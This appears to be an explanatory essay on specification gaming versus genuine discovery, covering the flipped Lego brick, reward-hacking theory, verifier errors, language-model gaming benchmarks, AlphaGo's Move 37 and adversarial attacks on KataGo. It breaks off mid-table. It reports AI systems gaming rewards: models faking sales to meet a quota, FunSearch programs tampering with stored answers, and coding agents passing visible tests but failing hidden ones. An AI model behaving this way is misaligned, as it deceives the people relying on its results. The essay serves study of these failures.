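# Novel Strategies and Specification Gaming: Two Results of Rewarding Only Outcomes

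## What it means to reward only the outcome

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what the person who set it wanted. It appears where a computer program searches for solutions and keeps those that score well. Searches of this kind have also produced solutions that experts admired and had never considered, such as a move in the board game Go so surprising that players first took it for an operator's mistake. In each case, somebody scored the result and did not prescribe the method. Researchers have found both gaming and novel solutions in games, robot simulations, circuit design and mathematics, and more recently in language models.

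### Searching by score

Reinforcement learning is the best-known search of this kind. A program, called an agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to increase its total reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to learn from the rewards alone. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. In chess, the reward can be just +1 for a win. When the policy is a large neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning, and most of the famous game-playing systems of the past decade used it.

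In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe artificial evolution as replication, variation and selection inside a computer. The program holds a population of candidate solutions, copies them, makes random changes to the copies and tests each one. A *fitness function* scores every candidate, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. For a legged robot, the fitness function might measure how far the robot walks before it falls. Some experiments have no fitness function. In these, digital organisms compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves persist. Nobody has set these organisms a task, so the idea of gaming hardly applies to them.

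In a newer variant, a language model makes the changes by rewriting candidate programs, and a scoring program ranks the results. The word *optimizer* covers all of these methods and any other procedure that searches for high-scoring solutions.

An *outcome-only reward* is a score that depends on the result and not on the method. A chess win earns +1 whether it took twenty moves or two hundred, and whether or not the opening appears in any book. Designers like such rewards because they often don't know a good method. But the result may be too rare to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a test, winning is easy to detect but happens so seldom that an agent can't learn from a reward for winning alone. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, which are extra points for intermediate steps, such as moving the mug nearer the sink.

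A shaping reward is also given for results, but smaller and earlier ones, so the agent is still free to choose how to achieve them. It also gives the agent a source of reward other than the outcome the designer cares about. This can change which behavior scores best overall, unless the shaping reward has a mathematical form called "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses the points it gained for approaching a goal when it moves away.

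### The brick that the robot flipped

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp one object and stack it precisely on another, which is hard to do with traditional control theory or hand-engineered methods. They reported policies that grasp and stack robustly, but the work became famous outside robotics for a reward that went wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used that failure as the opening example in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article that established much of the subject's vocabulary.

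The designers wanted a red Lego brick to end up on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face when the robot was not touching the brick, a condition that presumably kept the robot from earning the reward by holding the brick in the air. The robot flipped the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. If the two bricks are equally tall, flipping raises the bottom face about as high as stacking does, one brick's height above the table, and it is a far easier movement than lifting, aligning and letting go.

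Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description, not the learning algorithm. They note that a fuller description would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions look obvious now, but Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. A reader who hears the explanation along with the story will struggle to judge what the experimenter should have foreseen.

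The *specification* is everything that determines what counts as success in practice. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards, as well as the main reward. The specification also includes the *evaluator*, or verifier, which decides whether a solution succeeded. In this case the evaluator was code that took a height from a simulator; elsewhere it may be a set of software tests, a second neural network, a measuring instrument or a person watching a video. A *false acceptance* occurs when the evaluator passes a solution that the designer would reject. The *substrate* is the medium in which solutions run, here the physics simulator. The search can exploit the substrate's quirks whether or not the designer knows about them.

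*Intent* is what the designer wanted, including conditions that nobody wrote down. In one case described by Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved a lens system that outperformed, by a factor of two, the designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. The system met the formal specification even though one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

A *discovery* is an unforeseen solution that meets the intent. An *exploit* is a solution that earns the score without meeting the intent, and specification gaming means producing exploits. Many writers call this "reward hacking". Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function, including by a deployed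 model. The broader use matches specification gaming.

One definition of specification gaming requires that an action scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend it. "Did not intend" here has to mean "did not want" rather than "did not plan." AlphaGo's programmers did not plan the Go move that made their system famous, but the move was not gaming, because they wanted to win and were delighted that it helped. To tell gaming from a novel strategy, one has to know what the developers or users wanted, and the score does not include that information.

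### One ingenuity, two names for it

According to Krakovna and colleagues, an agent's ingenuity produces a desirable novel solution if the specification is right, and something like the flipped brick if it is wrong. Their example of a desirable solution is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Part of this claim is true by definition, because a "right" specification is one under which high-scoring solutions are the ones the designer wants. The substantive part is that the optimizer need not differ between the good case and the bad one. One consequence is that a small error in the specification may do no harm with a weak algorithm but start to matter with a stronger one. The weak algorithm never finds the intricate solution that the error allows, and instead produces something close to what the designer had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that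 getting the specification right can become more important as algorithms improve.

They add that novel solutions lie on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37 at the other, and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." No one needs an objective test for the cases at either end, but those in the middle are hard to classify, as a six-legged robot shows.

The robot's designers wanted it to keep walking after damage, so they used an evolutionary algorithm to build up a large stock of gaits in simulation. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one combination, none of the six feet ever touched the ground, and the team assumed that no gait could achieve this. The algorithm found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues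 class this as an unexpected but valid solution that went beyond what the experimenters thought possible. Dharna and colleagues mention the same robot in a list of examples, starting with creatures that fell over to score as fast walkers, and then refer to such behaviors as exploitative. Two of the lead authors, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, worked on both papers. Both readings are defensible. Elbow-walking is a useful gait if the aim was to prepare for a robot losing the use of its feet, but it counts as cheating if "walking" carried its ordinary meaning.

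According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether gaming is a problem also depends on what the developer is trying to do. Someone who develops reinforcement learning algorithms wants agents that get better at achieving whatever objective they receive. Atari video games serve as a benchmark for this, and an agent that finds a loophole in one is a good sign, because it has found a new way to reach the specified objective. Someone who wants Lego bricks stacked sees a loophole as a failure, and needs good reward design as well as a good algorithm.

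The charitable view holds only up to a point. A benchmark is meant to compare algorithms at some skill, and once one of them earns its points through a loophole, the scores no longer do that. The developer may admire the algorithm's search but still have to discard its score. But the distinction explains why researchers can write about the same events with both amusement and alarm.

### Where the stories come from

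Much of the evidence on this subject is anecdotal. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples from earlier lists and other researchers. In two larger efforts, researchers asked the people who ran the experiments to describe what happened.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Those who submitted the selected anecdotes became co-authors. The paper circulated from 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. It sorts its cases into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution found and used, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble something in biology. Because the collection covers good surprises as well as bad ones, it is more useful here than a list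 of failures.

*AI Finds A Way*, the sequel from August 2026, extends the exercise to the rest of machine learning, especially deep reinforcement learning and language models. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public. Dharna and colleagues advertised for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers who had told them a good story before, "e.g., over drinks at a conference". They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will lie or blackmail, and kept to surprises that came up while people were trying to do something else. Victoria Krakovna, Lehman and Clune are also co-authors, so the three main sources for the general picture are not independent.

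First-hand accounts are better evidence than hearsay. They establish that a surprising behavior occurred, and often how, but they can't establish how common such behavior is. That would require knowing how many runs gave the optimizer a chance to surprise someone, and nobody reports the uneventful runs. The way the accounts were selected biases the sample further. Dharna and colleagues asked for surprising behavior "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", which favors exploits over discoveries, and Lehman and colleagues describe their own selection as a "greatest hits" collection.

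Other habits lower the count. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and start again. By convention, they then publish only the final successful experiments, as if there had been no others. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so the proportion of exploits to discoveries in either collection is almost no guide to the proportion in practice. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and diversity of their cases that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but 32 chosen stories support only the weaker claim that surprise has occurred in many laboratories with many set-ups. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as the next step.

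Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured rates of specification gaming by running a range of language models through eight fixed settings, each with an opportunity to game the specification. They reported how often each model took the opportunity, with error bars. In one setting, the model has to log confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. A run counts as gaming if the model reaches the quota anyway. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. These are proper rates, but only for eight opportunities that the experimenters designed, and the settings leave hardly any room for a discovery. An honest model that cannot reach its sales quota has no brilliant alternative to find. There is still no figure for how often good surprises occur relative to bad ones.

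The stories can show the two results side by side, in enough detail to ask where each came from. Dharna and colleagues hold that the same optimization process drives the breakthroughs and the exploits, but the two might still depend on different freedoms. If discoveries come from search among legitimate strategies and exploits come from holes in the software, a designer could repair the software and lose nothing of value. If both depend on the same freedom, the harder question is whether anyone can restrict it so that the optimizer can still use good methods nobody has thought of, but not bad ones. A ban on particular methods covers only those somebody has already imagined, and a broader ban might have ruled out Move 37.

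## Why the same search finds both

In the simplest case, an evaluator looks at each result and accepts or rejects it. Let *A* be the set of solutions it accepts, *G* the set that meet the designer's intent, and *F* the set the designer foresaw. A discovery is in *A* and *G* but not in *F*, while an exploit is in *A* but not in *G*.

The search can go outside *F*, and its only feedback on each solution it tries is whether that solution is in *A*. All members of *A* earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither discoveries nor exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the same point formally about language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which answers are checked automatically. This training maximizes the probability that the evaluator accepts an answer, regardless of what share of the accepted answers is correct.

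Even when strategies earn equal reward, a search tends to find whichever is easiest to reach, and a learning system then produces more of what was rewarded. In a simulated one-step decision problem, Moya and colleagues varied the share of exploits among accepted answers at the start of training. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

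They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits. Every question came with a hint that had those two right and the earlier part wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can get a near-perfect score while almost all its answers are wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers had planted the exploit and trained the model on examples of it beforehand.

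### Ten accepted solutions

Suppose *A* contains ten solutions. The designer foresaw four of them, all good. Three more are good but unforeseen, and the other three are exploits. The designer could remove the exploits by allowing only foreseen methods, or by allowing any method and correcting the condition that a result has to meet.

| Rule | Foreseen and good | Discoveries | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
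| Original condition | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foreseen methods only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected condition on the outcome | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The rule about methods removes all six unforeseen solutions because it applies to good and bad surprises alike. The corrected condition removes only the three exploits. The extra conditions that Krakovna and colleagues suggest for the Lego task work the same way. With them, flipping the brick no longer earns a reward, but the robot can still lift it by any method that succeeds.

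Designers sometimes ban a single method instead. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning controller that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were surprised that this worked, but it strained the machine, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. The ban ruled out the harmful strategy, but also any harmless strategies that used the same coils. A limit on mechanical strain would have allowed the harmless ones.

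Correction is harder in practice than in the example with ten solutions, where somebody knows what the three exploits lack. A designer sees only a few members of *A*, and fixing one exploit may leave others in place. The proportion of accepted solutions that are genuine also depends on how rare good solutions were to begin with.

### When two rewards disagree

Many rewards are numerical scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if the optimizer can choose among enough policies, a designer usually can't write an incomplete reward for which a higher score never means a worse result.

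They compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward that the optimizer actually receives. Write J₁(π) for the total that policy π can expect under one of these rewards, and J₂(π) for its total under the other. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

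In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the owner's values rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two of the eight possible choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

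That second proxy is safe only because the robot's options are few and fixed. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can again rank a worse option above a better one. Cleaning only the attic still scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9.

The theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that, for some policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is in the set too. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically, or if one of them is *trivial* and gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, meets the condition. The condition still holds if a designer considers only policies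 that come close to the best possible score, or only those that act almost without randomness.

A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later occasions counting for less. Expected reward is therefore linear in these frequencies, and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for two reward functions differ at all, some small change in behavior raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. In an open set of policies, such a change is always possible.

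For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function can form an unhackable pair with at least one other that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes explicit the proof's unstated assumption that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the definition from wrong rewards to wrong simulators, where two policies may rank in opposite orders in simulation and in reality. For simulators, the same conditions on a finite set do not guarantee that a safe imperfect one exists.

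The impossibility theorem does not strictly cover real systems, because a neural network stored in a computer has finitely many possible settings and a program search tries finitely many programs. The result for finite sets offers little reassurance, though, since it establishes only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer wrote. A huge finite set may well behave much like a continuous one for most proxies that people would think of, but neither theorem proves that.

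Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. If the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each, the rewards are hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less to the owner. Yet the highest-scoring policy cleans the whole house, which is also what the owner wants most. The definition also counts reversals that no search is likely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too strict without that qualification and offers another.

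Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward, using small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They drew the rewards at random, so the percentage doesn't carry over to rewards that a designer would write. But it does show that an imperfect proxy can often be optimized heavily without such a fall.

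### Why the highest scores attract errors

The rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The simplest is *regressional*. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the option with the highest score also tends to have a large error. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild, because the winner's true quality is lower than its score but probably still above average.

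*Extremal Goodhart* can do more damage. A designer learns that a score tracks quality among ordinary solutions, and a strong search then moves outside that range. The score may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or it may have been right for that range, with a different regime beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits, so measured speed no longer relates to storm damage as it did before. The change can be sharp, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this makes it harder to anticipate than regressional error.

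Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI optimized a language model too hard for positive sentiment, as judged by a second model. According to Dharna and colleagues, the language model then steered every story it continued towards a wedding party. Christiano guessed that the second model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

More search makes scoring errors matter more. Suppose that out of a thousand possible solutions, 999 are scored accurately and the last is worthless but gets the highest score because of a bug. A search that tries ten solutions at random has a 1% chance of including the worthless one. A search that tries all thousand is certain to include it, and will choose it. If the last solution instead scored highest because it was brilliant, the odds would be the same, and the smaller search would miss it 99% of the time.

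An extreme score is therefore evidence of something unusual, whether good or bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how often very large errors occur in a measure (the tail of its error distribution) determines whether over-optimizing it is useless for the goal or harmful. If the score has no errors, as with a win at Go, even an extreme search will not find any.

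### What more capable agents did

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether greater capability makes gaming worse. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and evaluated them with the true ones. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

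The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these it fell suddenly, because agents beyond a certain size switched to a different kind of behavior. In one traffic task, a car had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down while the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. The proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated in that task, which was unusual. In the other tasks the correlation was mostly strong and positive, and gaming still occurred.

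The pandemic task shows that whether a strategy counts as a discovery or as gaming can depend on what the designers intended. The flawed reward covered health and the economy but left out the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Judged by health and the economy alone, that might pass for a discovery. It counted as gaming because the true reward also included the political cost.

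Greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one flawed reward paid the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so collected more points. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.)

More recent tests of coding models point partly the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests that check features individually, and held back tests that combine those features. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Scores dropped less for stronger models on the hidden tests, but even the strongest did somewhat worse. Some of this drop may reflect incompetence rather than gaming, since weak programmers also write features that don't work together. *EvilGenie*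 (2025) also reports that gaming generally falls as models solve more problems. However, o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed more on ambiguous problems, and gaming may have moved to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with substantially more gaming.

These results are compatible with the older ones. In the traffic task, stopping the car scored higher than merging, so a better optimizer was more likely to find that strategy. In the coding tasks, a correct program also passes every visible test, and a stronger model is more likely to write one. Greater capability can therefore help a model find both exploits and real solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that longer search also gave agents more chances to do both, and the gap between visible and hidden test results remained.

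### A weak claim and a strong claim

The idea that creativity and gaming go together can be a weak claim, that one process produces both, or a strong claim, that nobody can separate them. If the strong claim is true, any measure that excludes exploits must also exclude some discoveries.

The weak claim has good support because the argument about *A* and *G* does not depend on the kind of optimizer, and some systems have produced both results. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program search that uses a language model, found new solutions to a long-standing problem in combinatorics. On other occasions, its programs tampered with the memory that held the correct answer.

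The strong claim does not always hold. When *A* equals *G*, every accepted solution is good, so there are no exploits to exclude and the optimizer can keep every discovery. The corrected condition in the ten-solution example makes *A* equal *G*. A correct referee program for Go does too, if all anyone wants is a win within the rules.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows for a proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does. Where the rankings differ, it proves that the proxy and the true reward put at least one pair of policies in opposite order. It does not prove that a search will find the worse policy of the pair, or that fixing the reward would prevent even one discovery, so it does not establish the strong claim.

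A narrower version of the strong claim holds. Moya and colleagues proved that if the evaluator is the only source of information about correctness, no one can tell from the training record, however complete, whether any accepted answers are exploits. With the same evaluator, training proceeds identically in a world where every accepted answer is correct and a world where some are wrong, so an alarm that relies on the record will go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based on that record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers.

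The missing information has to come from outside the score. In the digit task, it came from audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct. When Moya and colleagues used the audits to steer training, the model reached 97.2% correctness with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with about a quarter audited. Correctness was easy to check in this task because the rules for replacing digits determine it. By contrast, an auditor judging Move 37 on sight might well have marked it as a mistake.

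## Strategies in games that no human taught

Board and card games are the clearest setting for discovery because their rules determine which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won. A legal win counts, however odd the strategy looks. Experts may think a strategy absurd, but they can't dismiss it for long if it keeps beating them. Nobody had to judge Move 37 on sight, for example, because the game went on and AlphaGo won it.

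A game-playing program usually has no way to cheat. AlphaGo could only choose among legal moves, so it couldn't shift a stone already on the board or change the score.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, a lead researcher on AlphaGo, says players learn from an early age to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. A higher shoulder hit gives the opponent a lot of territory underneath. On March 10, 2016, in the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line. In DeepMind's London office, people who had helped build the program spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the move was for.

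AlphaGo chose its moves with neural networks and a tree search. One network, the policy network, suggested moves. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), it first learned to predict human experts' moves from about thirty million positions. It then improved through *self-play*, playing millions of games against copies of itself. During a match, the tree search looked ahead along promising lines of play, estimated the chance of winning from the positions it reached, and spent more effort on the lines that did well.

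AlphaGo put the probability that a human professional would play Move 37 at about one in ten thousand. This figure doesn't measure how good the move was. A program trained only to imitate people would almost never have played it, but AlphaGo also estimated its chance of winning, and that estimate could outweigh its prediction of what a human would play.

*Language Has Two Parameters* credits AlphaGo's shoulder hit to self-play. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes Fan Hui, a professional player who examined the match data at DeepMind, who emphasized the search instead. A few moves earlier, AlphaGo had been predicting a different continuation, and it found the shoulder hit only after Lee's move 36. The two explanations are compatible because the search evaluated positions using networks trained through self-play.

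Winning a game isn't evidence that every move in it was good. Silver credits Move 37 with creating a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026) reanalyzed the game with KataGo, a later, freely available program that plays far better than any human. They found that AlphaGo's winning chances jumped most at move 50. Lee played the even-numbered moves, so the jump probably reflects a mistake by Lee.

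This doesn't count against Move 37. An engine's estimate assumes good play from both sides, so it tends to change sharply after a bad move and stay about the same after the best available move. Better support for Move 37 is that professionals were trying early fifth-line plays within months.

### With and without human examples

AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner test of what a reward for winning can produce than its predecessor AlphaGo, because it learned from self-play alone, while AlphaGo had started from human games. Silver reports that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the *joseki* that humans play, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favor of sequences that nobody knew, which top professionals now study.

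AlphaGo Zero had already found and used the human sequences when it switched to others under the same reward, so the switch was not due to a failure to find the human ones.

Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. The program Libratus beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, and the size of its bets surprised them. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalled that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a pot of $100, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Players call a bet larger than the pot an *overbet*. Bad players make overbets for no reason, so good players had long ignored the tactic.

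Overbets work if the player makes them in the right situations and with the right balance of hands, because the opponent then can't tell a bluff from an unbeatable hand. Brown remembered professionals with the second-best possible hand taking five minutes to decide whether to call. The professionals lost even though Brown's team gave them a daily log of every hand the program had held. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

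In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) link Libratus to counterfactual regret minimization, whereas Dharna and colleagues call Libratus a neural-network program. In counterfactual regret minimization, a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. The method needs no record of human play.

In Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War and form alliances that they are free to break. The no-press version, also called Gunboat Diplomacy, forbids them to talk. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play alone isn't enough for such games, because a good player has to cooperate with humans. They therefore trained their program, Diplodocus, to score well while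 staying close to a model that imitated human players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other player who played more than two games.

Diplodocus still played Germany in a way that experts avoid. Germany usually relies on armies, but the program built mostly fleets early on and sent them against Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so this left the western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's other Diplomacy program, Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that most French players didn't attack because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them.

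Zijlstra has borrowed some of Diplodocus's ideas, such as heading for easily defended areas when under attack, but not the full German opening. Zijlstra suspects that the opening could raise experienced players' average results, but hates the thought of throwing away a game that would otherwise have gone well. The program was rewarded only for its average result, while a person may also care about how badly a single game can go.

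These programs used human play to different degrees. AlphaGo started from it, AlphaGo Zero and Libratus used none, and Diplodocus was kept close to it throughout training. Strictly, only AlphaGo Zero and Libratus learned from outcomes alone. AlphaGo and Diplodocus show that programs can discover new strategies even when they use human examples, but because all four programs succeeded, these cases can't establish whether such examples make discovery rarer.

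### What professionals learned from the machines

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether human Go play improved after AlphaGo. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the Go program KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the win rate after that move and after the human's. The human move's quality was 100% minus the difference between the two win rates. For example, if KataGo estimated a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the human's, the human move scored 97%.

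After adjusting for differences between individual players, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years. It then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

Researchers measured the novelty of a Go game by how early it reached a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the database. As the database grew, the first new move had tended to come later and later, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier.

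The study also compared the quality of novel and familiar moves. Before the new programs, a novel move scored 0.61 percentage points lower than a familiar one, other things being equal. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.09 points worse on average. These results suggest that playing a novel move no longer put players at much of a disadvantage, but they don't show that novelty was an advantage in itself.

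Players probably did more than memorize the programs' moves. Move quality still rose when Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of moves after move 20 also rose, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. When the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the archive, dated as if they came before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

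This is good evidence that professionals learned more than a list of moves. But the study has no comparison group of players without access to the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of cause open. The study also used only KataGo to rate play, so players who had trained with such programs may have scored somewhat higher for playing like them.

Cerioli and colleagues instead measured how strongly the fate of stones in one part of the board depends on play elsewhere, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled closer to the engines' level. However, it had begun rising around 2008, when weaker tree-search programs were appearing. They also cite research that found players converging on fewer patterns. Both findings can be true, since players may abandon the old sequences and still play more alike.

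### Beating KataGo without playing well

Diplodocus's naval strategy for Germany did well against people who underrated it, but might do badly once people playing France learned to attack. A win proves only that a strategy works against that particular opponent. Wang and colleagues took this to an extreme by training programs, called adversaries, solely to beat fixed copies of KataGo. An adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

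The *pass-adversary*, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without tree search. It won on a scoring technicality. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead (doomed to capture) and remove them. Programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board and give a player no points for an empty area that also touches enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left dead stones scattered across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with KataGo getting no points for that area.

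Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. But the researchers repeated the training against that version and got the *cyclic-adversary*, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

The cyclic-adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to be superhuman. Even with ten million steps per move, an unrepaired KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

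The pass-adversary's win looks like an exploit because it depends on a difference between the formal scoring rule and how people play Go. Human players would have removed the dead stones, and KataGo would have won. The cyclic win looks like a strategy because it relies on capturing stones, which is an ordinary part of Go. People can also learn it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

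Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in KataGo, so for them both strategies were discoveries. Someone who rewarded wins against KataGo to train a strong Go player would call both exploits. The choice of opponent is part of the specification, and beating KataGo was a poor proxy for playing Go well.

The passing weakness was also easier to fix than the cyclic one. A single rule stopped the passing trick, but nobody has a rule for when a ring of stones is in danger. KataGo's developers instead started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original cyclic-adversary then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games against a KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move.

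Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo. They also tried nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, but new attacks beat both defenses.

| Defense | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
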